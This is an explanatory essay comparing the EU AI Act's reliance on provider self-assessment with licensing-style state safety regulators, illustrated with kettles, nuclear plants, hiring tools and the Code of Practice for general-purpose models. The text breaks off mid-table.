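# EU self-assessment and a state safety regulator: two ways of regulating large AI systems

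## What it means to check yourself and what it means to be licensed

AI regulation consists of the laws and official practices governments use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence can do. The European Union published the first comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, in July 2024. Parts of the Act already apply. Its last rules take effect in August 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

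The Act sorts AI systems by how much harm their use could do, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring. The Act's main requirements apply to the next level, high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. Limited-risk systems have lighter duties, and the Act does not regulate the many remaining systems. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can do many tasks and go into many products.

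Under the EU AI Act, the company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, usually checks the system itself before selling it, and public authorities oversee the process. The alternative is a state agency that reviews large AI systems, inspects the companies that build them and can stop a release, much as safety regulators do with oil platforms. Both approaches are far older than AI, and a kettle and a nuclear plant illustrate them more clearly than software does.

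### Before release and after harm

Some rules tell a company what it must do before it releases a product, while others make it pay after someone has been hurt. The EU's 2024 product liability directive is the second kind, and it expressly covers software. However, *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) points out that an injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the law covers, and that the defect caused it. A proposed AI liability directive would have made some of this easier to prove, but the EU withdrew it.

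Liability is attractive for a new technology because no official has to know in advance what will go wrong. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, note that liability alone is sometimes too weak to make firms behave as society would want, especially over pollution. A court also cannot collect more than a company owns, which matters if the harm is very large.

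A rule can apply before a product is released without requiring an official to look at the product by then. When a duty begins and when an outsider first checks it are separate choices, and the kettle example shows how far apart the two dates can be.

### Four instruments

An electric kettle sold in the EU falls under *Directive 2014/35/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which governs ordinary electrical equipment. The manufacturer assembles the technical documents, makes sure that the kettle meets the directive's requirements, and declares "on his sole responsibility" that it does. It then puts on the CE mark and sells the kettle. This process is called self-declaration, and no outside examiner takes part. The directive's preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2014) says that the manufacturer is best placed to carry out the assessment because it knows the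 design and production process in detail.

In third-party certification, the examiner belongs neither to the company nor, as a rule, to the government. The EU calls such an examiner a notified body. *Regulation on electrical equipment*, a page by BAuA, the German federal institute for occupational safety, describes a notified body as an independent, certified testing body. Similarly, Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals requires a state-authorised planner to certify each firm's plan for using less of them. How independent the examiner is depends a good deal on who chooses and pays it.

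Under inspection, a company may start work without asking for permission, but officials can come and look. How much they see varies widely. American law requires inspectors to be in meat plants continuously, where they look at the carcasses and smell them. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes an Australian drug factory that the health department visited for one day a year, with a single inspector and advance warning. The parent company's team of three came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. Even in American nuclear power, the government monitored only 1 or 2 percent of safety-related activities in a year, according to figures from the late 1980s cited in *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992).

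Under licensing, by contrast, an activity is unlawful until it is authorised. *Permissioning and licensing*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a licence as an authorisation for work "which would otherwise be unlawful". The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* allows regulations to prohibit a specified activity except under a licence or with an authority's consent, and to provide for changing or revoking the licence later. Even with a licence, the operator of a nuclear plant must stop at set stages, called hold points, until Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives written consent to continue. ONR can also direct the operator not to continue with an activity.

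If an official does nothing, the kettle still goes on sale, but work at the nuclear plant remains stopped.

Most workplace-safety agencies mainly inspect and rarely license. HSE grants licences only for "very specific work activities", such as making explosives and stripping asbestos. For offshore oil and gas installations, it instead gives permission by accepting a safety case, which is the operator's documented argument that the installation is acceptably safe. The American counterpart, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, writes rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals and enforces them largely through inspection. A proposal for a "state safety regulator" for AI could therefore mean any of several designs, which differ on the most disputed point, whether a company needs permission before it releases a model.

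### Rules that the firm writes and the state enforces

The kettle directive is based on the idea that the maker knows best. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, agreed that companies can be more capable of policing themselves than the government is, but thought they were not necessarily more willing to. The company inspectors he studied in the drug industry had better training than the government's and more freedom to set traps. One manager periodically slipped weak samples into a test run to see whether his laboratory staff would report them. But when action is voluntary, Braithwaite argued, a firm will fix the problems that cost it money and those that cost nothing to fix, and will commonly ignore advice that is expensive in the longer run.

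His answer was enforced self-regulation, which he later developed with the American legal scholar Ian Ayres. The government requires each company to write safety rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and it cannot approve anything below the legislature's minimum. Citizens' groups can comment at this stage. The company then pays for its own inspectors, while government staff mainly check that those inspectors are independent and tough enough. If management overrules the inspectors, the head of compliance commits a crime by not telling the agency.

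Ayres and Braithwaite call this self-regulation "enforced" because the state both requires the firm to regulate itself and can punish breaches of the rules the firm wrote. They distinguish it from coregulation, where an industry association writes the rules for everyone and the government oversees them.

Part of the argument for letting each firm have different rules is mathematical, and Braithwaite takes it from the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser. Suppose complying with a standard costs a firm C, the chance of detection if it does not comply is p, and detection would cost it F. A firm that considers only money complies when C is less than p × F. If the government tightens the standard, C rises steeply while p × F stays about the same. The firms that still comply become safer, but fewer firms comply, and past some point a stricter rule gives a worse result overall. That point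 comes sooner for a firm with an old plant than for one about to build, so a regulator may get more safety by setting different requirements for each.

The same inequality applies when a law sets a large fine. To a firm with a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, a €10 million penalty is an expected cost of €500,000.

Enforced self-regulation is demanding for the agency, which has to understand each company well enough to know when the company's rules are weak. Public comment adds delay. Braithwaite cites figures showing that American nuclear construction permits in 1973 took six months on average when only the applicant took part and 29 months when an objector had full standing. Reviewing each company's rules would be more manageable in an industry with a handful of firms, which is roughly the case for the largest AI models.

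### A duty to plan

Coglianese and Lazer classify regulation by the stage of a firm's work that it governs. A technology-based rule specifies what the firm does, such as which equipment it installs. A performance-based rule specifies the result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical. Management-based regulation, their own term, governs an earlier stage, planning. The firm must identify its hazards, write procedures to control them, train its staff, monitor what happens and correct what goes wrong, but the law does not specify the procedures.

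American meat and poultry processors must write a plan that identifies the points in production where they can control contamination and sets a limit for each. They choose the limits themselves and must keep records. Federal inspectors can read the plan and the records and take samples, but a firm does not need their approval before it starts. A firm breaks the law if its plan turns out to be inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

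Coglianese and Lazer regard management-based regulation as closely related to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, and the two do overlap. But Braithwaite's scheme requires an official to approve the firm's rules, while in management-based regulation that approval is optional. Sometimes firms don't even have to carry out their plans. The Massachusetts law requires firms to write a plan for reducing toxic chemicals but not to follow it, in the hope that managers who have to look for savings will want to make them.

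On this analysis, planning duties make most sense when the regulator cannot cheaply measure the harm it wants to prevent and the firms differ widely or change quickly. Kettles meet neither condition, since they are much alike and a laboratory can test them all for electric shock. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI meets both. An AI-assisted braking system can still be tested like ordinary brakes, they say, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for a uniform test. They see the planning approach in Article 9 of the EU Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management. The Act also contains fixed rules, including outright bans and a provision on the statistical properties of training data.

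Some evidence suggests that such duties work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food rules took effect. In both fields, though, regulators can eventually measure the emissions or count the patients. It is less clear what they would measure for rare, severe failures of AI models, and a regulator who cannot measure results has trouble telling whether a well-written plan is a good one. Coglianese and Lazer argue that, in general, firms will probably not carry out plans that cost them much unless the regulator can make them take the public's goals seriously.

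### Why "self-enforcing" is shorthand

Companies assess themselves under the EU Act, but public authorities enforce it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Act as a combination of industry-led self-regulation and public enforcement, and adds that it relies unusually heavily on self-regulation compared with earlier EU product law.

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the provider's own certification is enough before release for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. After release, a network of national market surveillance authorities takes over and can order a system that breaks the rules off the market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require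 changes. The Act also provides for fines, and enforcement of the rules already in force began on 2 August 2026.

Legal powers need people to use them, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) found that most member states had not yet set up the institutions responsible for correction. The Act also lacks the central feature of Braithwaite's scheme, because officials do not normally approve a high-risk provider's rules in advance. In regulation theory's terms, the Act is mostly management-based regulation, with self-declaration before release and state enforcement afterwards.

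### Five questions to ask of any regime

Labels such as "self-regulation" and "licensing" hide a good deal, and five plainer questions do more to separate one regime from another:

1. Who sets the standard?
2. Who checks that the company meets it?
3. Does the check come before or after release?
4. Who can stop the activity?
5. What does a breach cost?

The standard may come from a legislature, an agency, a private standards body or the company itself. For the most advanced AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad legal principles and close oversight, then moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. The paper assumes that regulators are currently better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed requirements. Principles leave companies less certain of their duties and are harder and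 more expensive to enforce than specific rules, but specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

The person who checks a product may have no power to stop it, and some regulators have more power to stop it than others. An authority that can order a product off the market must find a problem before it can act, while a licensing agency only has to withhold approval. The difference is tolerable for kettles, because a shop can take them off the shelf, but a company that has put a model online for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, name the rapid spread of models as one of three reasons why advanced models need their own rules. They leave open whether to have a supervisory authority that punishes violations or to require a licence for releasing a model and perhaps for developing one, and they warn against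 both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

A company that breaks the rules may face a fine, a criminal conviction or the loss of its permission to operate. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an agency that can impose severe sanctions will need to use them less often, because companies take its milder requests seriously.

### Computation thresholds

Regulators also have to define whom a regime covers, and they often do this with a number. The electrical directive applies to alternating current between 50 and 1,000 volts, according to the testing company cetecom advanced's *Low Voltage Directive 2014/35/EU* page. American chemical-safety rules apply to plants that hold more than a set quantity of a listed substance. For AI models, the number is usually the amount of computation used in training, in which a developer runs data through a model to adjust its internal values, or parameters.

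The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and it attaches extra safety duties to such models. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of words on which the model trains. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 operations, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. It would be well below 10^26, the threshold ten times as high that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used for its main reporting duty. Schuett and colleagues observe that the order's reporting requirements applied to systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. President Trump has since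 rescinded the order.

A developer can calculate how much computation a model's training will use before anyone knows what the model can do, so a computation threshold is useful for duties that begin before testing. But computation measures danger only indirectly. Anderljung and colleagues propose it as a first filter that regulators should refine, because better data and new algorithms can produce a leading model without the largest training run. The filter also misses narrow systems. In one experiment they cite, researchers used a drug-discovery program to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

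## The EU's high-risk systems: the company examines itself

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply according to what a system is for, with no computation threshold. They cover a small program that ranks job applicants but not a far larger one that writes poetry.

No provider has to follow these rules yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU adopted amendments known as the AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendments moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. There is no record yet of how well providers examine themselves under the Act, so the evidence for and against self-assessment has to come from other industries.

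### Every tier in one hiring department

The Act's tiers are easiest to see side by side in a single office. The hiring department of a large employer might consider buying these five tools:

| Tool | Tier | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Reads applicants' emotions from video interviews | Prohibited | Not sell it for this use |
| Scores and ranks CVs | High-risk | Meet the Act's main requirements and assess the system before sale |
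| Puts information from CVs into a searchable database | Listed as high-risk, but exempt | Write down why it is exempt, and register it |
| Answers applicants' questions as a chatbot | Transparency duties | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
| Checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording | The rest | Nothing specific to this kind of tool |

The ranking, database and advertisement examples come from the European Commission's *Employment* page.

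Besides social scoring, the European Commission's list of prohibited practices includes harmful manipulation, scraping the internet to build face-recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers software that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks this rule only if its system is designed to make such images, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. So even under this ban, the provider is the first to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

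The transparency duties are much lighter. Besides the rule on chatbots, they require providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers whose systems were already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Some AI systems are high-risk because of Annex I, a list of EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside examiner to assess the product.

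The Act therefore relies on laws that mostly predate modern AI to decide which products are dangerous. Jacobs, Kuch and Deu, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that the resulting risk classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. A lift needs outside examination because it can fall, which has little to do with how its software might go wrong. The Omnibus narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. A product also no longer qualifies if it needs outside examination only because it might cause radio interference. Machinery no longer falls under the main regime, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.

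The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. Most of the public argument about the Act concerns these uses, because they affect people's rights more than their physical safety and no older product law covers them.

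A provider can decide that its own listed system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

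The provider applies this test itself, without needing approval. It must document its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database, and give the documentation to an authority on request. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement, but providers no longer have to summarise their grounds on the form. They must still name the condition they rely on. A journalist or a rejected applicant can therefore see that a company considers its tool exempt and under which condition, but can't see the company's reasons for thinking the condition is met.

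A small difference in what software does can determine whether it is high-risk. In the European Commission's examples, software that organises CVs so that recruiters can search them is exempt, but software that produces a "top 5 candidates" list is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The first product would probably become high-risk if an update made it sort search results by suitability. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on such cases by February 2026. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, a draft was open for public comment until 23 July.

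Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies its system to avoid the requirements, but only if they notice the misclassification. They are most likely to miss systems whose providers have decided, wrongly but in good faith, that the rules do not apply.

### A CV-ranking tool, step by step

A start-up that sells software for ranking job applicants must first build it to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15.

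Article 9 requires the start-up to manage risk continuously. It must identify foreseeable harms, such as the software ranking women or disabled applicants lower than equally qualified men, then reduce them and test the result. Past hiring decisions are convenient training data, but they carry past discrimination, so Article 10 requires the start-up to examine its data for bias and correct what it finds. This can be hard to do without knowing applicants' ethnicity or health. The Omnibus restates the conditions for using such sensitive data: the use must be strictly necessary, other data (including artificial or anonymised data) must be inadequate, and the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

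The start-up writes technical documentation (Article 11), makes the tool keep logs automatically (Article 12), and gives employers instructions that explain how accurate the tool is and where it fails (Article 13). It designs the tool so that a recruiter can understand, override or ignore a ranking (Article 14). The tool must also be appropriately accurate and resistant to errors and cyberattacks (Article 15).

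Hardly any of these requirements has a fixed threshold. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy for a CV-ranking tool, and Article 9 requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable. The start-up chooses its own measures and limits, much as American meat processors do under their food-safety plans.

Article 17 also requires the company to have a quality management system, which sets out in writing its arrangements for design, testing, data handling, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. Small and medium-sized firms may simplify parts of it.

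Then comes the conformity assessment. For a hiring tool the Act prescribes internal control, which Annex VI describes in a few lines. According to DATUREX's *Annex VI* page, which reproduces the official text, the provider carries out three verifications:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15.
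3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the product after sale, match the documentation.

These checks mostly compare documents with other documents. The start-up will have tested its software earlier, under Article 9, but Annex VI does not require a new test, nor does it require that the people who check the file be different from those who wrote it. A careful company will separate the two jobs anyway, but a careless one can satisfy the wording of the annex by holding a meeting.

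The remaining steps are formal. The Act's original text, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the provider to sign an EU declaration of conformity and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. By signing, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance. It attaches the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the software online, and registers itself and the system in the EU database. After that, it can start selling the system without any official having examined it.

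If someone later modifies the system substantially, the provider must repeat the assessment. Changes that result from the software learning from new CVs do not require a repeat if the provider foresaw them and described them in the original file.

The start-up has probably built its tool on a general-purpose model bought from a much larger company, so it may know rather little about the most important part of its own product. The Omnibus addresses this with Article 25, which requires a written agreement that the supplier will provide the information and technical access the start-up needs. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A ten-person company may still struggle to get useful answers from one of the largest firms in the world.

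Second, the rules largely exempt products already on sale. If the start-up lawfully sells the first copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling that version without meeting any of the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Most software changes often enough that the exemption should cover fewer products over time, but it rewards providers that release early and then leave the design alone.

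### When an outsider must look

Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment. These systems include remote identification, software that sorts people into categories by their bodily features, and emotion recognition where the Act does not ban it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications written by the Commission, to show that its system meets the requirements. If those do not exist, or if the provider has followed only part of them, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation.

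The provider can choose any notified body authorised for the work, and pays its fees. Certificates for listed systems last at most four years, and the body must reassess the system before extending one. The body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate before it expires.

When the customer is a police force or an immigration or asylum authority, the provider cannot choose its examiner, and the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This is the only part of the high-risk regime where a public authority may have to approve a system before anyone uses it, which comes close to licensing.

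For AI in products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law. A notified body that already examines products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, but under the Omnibus it must apply for separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus also confirms that adding AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside examiner. If the product law allows manufacturers that follow harmonised standards to assess themselves, they can still do so as long as they also follow standards that cover the AI requirements.

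Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend outside examination to hiring, credit and the other listed uses without a new act of Parliament. It would do this by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

### What a standard does to the burden of proof

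A harmonised standard sets out in technical detail how to meet a vague legal duty. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write one, assesses the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

Following a standard shifts the burden of proof from the start-up to the authority. Without one, the start-up must show from its own evidence that its system's accuracy is "appropriate" and its data good enough, and an inspector who disagrees can ask it to justify every choice. If it follows a standard, it can cite that as evidence, and an authority that wants to act against it must show that the system falls short anyway. Compliance with a standard is voluntary in law, but few companies will give up that advantage.

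For biometric systems, standards can also remove the need for an outside examiner. Once the Official Journal lists a full set of standards, a provider of face-recognition software that has followed all of them may switch to internal control.

The standards are late. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. The European Parliament and Council gave the lack of standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refuse the job, miss the deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. Following these specifications creates the same presumption of conformity as following the standards. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

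### What happens after release

Once the tool is on sale, the start-up has to monitor how it performs and report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination against older applicants would count. The start-up generally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and less time for deaths and widespread harm.

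The authority can demand documents and data, including source code if other ways of checking have failed, and can inspect the company's premises unannounced. If a system breaks the rules, the authority can order the provider to fix it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority can also act against a system that complies with the rules but still endangers people.

Enforcement depends heavily on who brings problems to the authority's attention. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, not the ranking of ten thousand other people that would reveal a pattern. According to the preamble in the Council of the EU's text of the Act, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement should be able to complain to the authority, and people should have a right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them is based mainly on a high-risk system. The Act also extends EU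 whistleblower protection to people who report breaches. Under the Omnibus, equality bodies and other authorities that enforce fundamental rights can obtain a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority. An equality body with several similar complaints is much better placed than a single applicant to find out what went wrong.

If the same company or corporate group makes both the hiring tool and the general-purpose model it is built on, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises the tool. The Omnibus gave the Office the power to enter and seal premises, question staff and order access to the system. The Office can also impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply.

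Article 99 sets the upper limits on fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breach of the main duties on high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. Each member state writes its own detailed rules within these limits, and the penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 99 Penalties*).

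A software group with €2 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €60 million for selling a hiring tool that breaks the rules, while a start-up with €5 million in turnover could owe at most €150,000. If the start-up had a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most €7,500, far less than a proper bias audit is likely to cost. A small provider with only one product has more to fear from an order to withdraw it.

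All of this depends on national authorities, which the Act told member states to designate by August 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* found that at least 14 of the 27 still lacked the necessary institutions in April 2026. Three months later, the Omnibus listed the late arrival of national authorities as one of its reasons for delay. Spain is further along, and its AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guide to conformity assessment. But even a formally established authority may lack engineers, and the postponement gives governments until December 2027 to hire them.

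### The case against self-assessment

The best-known criticisms come from the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They pointed out that almost every provider of a listed system would assess itself, and that even the exception for biometrics would shrink once standards were published. They were discussing the Commission's first proposal, but the final law kept its basic procedure for high-risk systems.

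Their more fundamental objection is to the standards themselves. They argue that much of the real rule-making under the Act would happen in CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose committees draw heavily on industry and which have far more experience with the strength of materials than with discrimination law. Deciding how large a gap a hiring tool may produce between the success rates of men and women is a political question. If a committee answers it in a technical document, elected politicians have little say, and people affected by the tool may never learn that anyone made the decision. Many standards are also sold under copyright, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest required the Commission to release several harmonised standards on toy safety.

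Some of these complaints are weaker now. The final Act gives affected people a right to complain to an authority, which the 2021 draft did not. Article 41 also lets the Commission step in when standards don't adequately address fundamental rights. But the Commission must first ask the private standards bodies and wait for them to fail, so the criticism of who writes the rules largely stands.

Defenders of self-assessment usually argue that it is proportionate. The listed uses cover thousands of products, from exam-marking software to credit models, and sending each to an outside examiner would be expensive for small firms, even when their systems may do little harm. Examiners with the right skills are also scarce. The Act's preamble justifies limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" on the grounds that certifiers' current experience is in product safety. This is a reasonable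 argument for starting slowly but a weaker one for keeping the current rules, since a market for AI examiners is unlikely to grow while the law gives most companies no reason to hire one.

### The breast-implant scandal

Defenders can also point out that outside examiners fail, as in the EU's notorious breast implant case. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone implants that women received in dozens of countries. EU law required PIP to use a notified body, so it hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing organisation, which approved its quality system in 1997. In March 2010 the French regulator inspected the factory and found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. A French court later convicted the founder of fraud.

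TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice. It had not tested the implants or read the purchasing records, which might have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read such records, but had to act once they had evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

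The PIP case shows that a certificate can mean little when the company pays the examiner, knows when the examiner is coming and controls what the examiner sees. It gives little support to self-assessment, because PIP deceived its notified body for years and would have found the fraud even easier without an outside examiner. A visit by public inspectors ended the fraud. The EU drew roughly this lesson for medical devices, and its 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. For a CV-ranking tool, only the market surveillance authority could make an unannounced visit, and the Act doesn't specify how often it must do so.

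### What happened when American states made factories plan

Better evidence for the Act's approach comes from the American states that, like Massachusetts, made factories plan cuts in toxic chemicals. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear tested whether these laws worked. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in toxic releases in 14 states with planning laws with those elsewhere. Comparing changes, not just levels, guards against a misleading result if the states with planning laws had cleaner industry to begin with.

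Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by roughly 30 percent more than they otherwise would have, and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded. This would fit Coglianese and Lazer's view that firms seldom carry out expensive plans without pressure from a regulator.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this to AI. The plants reported their own releases to a federal register, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting rather than in actual releases, although plants outside the planning states filed the same reports. More importantly, anyone could look up a plant's releases in that register, but there is no comparable public figure for how many qualified people a hiring tool has wrongly rejected. The Act's database will list each tool and its purpose,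 but not how well it treats applicants.

Still, a law that required only planning produced a substantial reduction of 30 percent, which makes self-assessment hard to dismiss as a formality. The effect's fading over time matters just as much for the Act. A notified body's certificate for a biometric system expires after at most four years unless the body reassesses the system. A provider's own assessment of a CV-ranking tool has no expiry date, so the tool can stay on sale until someone substantially modifies it or an authority intervenes.

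## The EU's largest models: a central supervisor without a licence

Each of the 27 EU countries will police CV-ranking tools through its own authorities, but the AI Office in Brussels is the only supervisor of the general-purpose models those tools are built on. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to order a model off the EU market. It is the closest thing in EU law to a dedicated safety regulator for AI, but a company doesn't need its permission to release a model.

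### Which models count

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The extra duties for systemic-risk models usually start at a hundred times that number of operations. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, the legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission takes to mean capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure that precisely, so the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

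The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model, though over the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so arguing doesn't delay them.

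A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day its model passes 10^25 operations, or of the day it becomes known that the model will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission should normally receive the notice before training has finished. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

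The threshold may soon cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. Raising it would let the Office concentrate on the leading developers, but would miss more models that reach the same abilities with less computation.

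Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely take on the original provider's duties. The Commission treats them as providers only if their changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, far more than a start-up uses to tune a hiring tool.

### What the law asks for

Article 53 covers all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties: keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two unless they pose systemic risk.

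Article 55 adds the safety duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page shows that these risks can arise from the model's development as well as its sale and use.

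These duties are about as open-ended as the "appropriate" accuracy that Article 15 requires of a hiring tool. The Act doesn't define how much systemic risk is too much. A harmonised standard could eventually fill in the detail and would bring the usual presumption of conformity. Until then, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code in July 2025, after nine months of drafting by independent experts with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter is voluntary. A company that does not sign it must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

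A company that signs first writes its own framework for managing systemic risk. For each serious risk, it divides models into tiers by what they can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Four risks are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would need and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It might decide, for example, that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs filters on its answers and much tighter security around its weights, the numbers set during training.

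Before release, the company assesses the model against its framework. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has promised not to proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

The company sets out the result in a model report for the AI Office. The report must justify the decision to proceed and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The examples are a sensible requirement, because a summary score can hide a badly designed test. The report also describes how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

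The Code also calls for outside evaluators to test a model before release, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one the company has already shown to be safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The company chooses the evaluators but has to explain its choice. After release, it must give independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It promises not to retaliate against researchers who follow its rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

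All this gives the Office information at several points:

| When | What the AI Office should receive |
|---|---|
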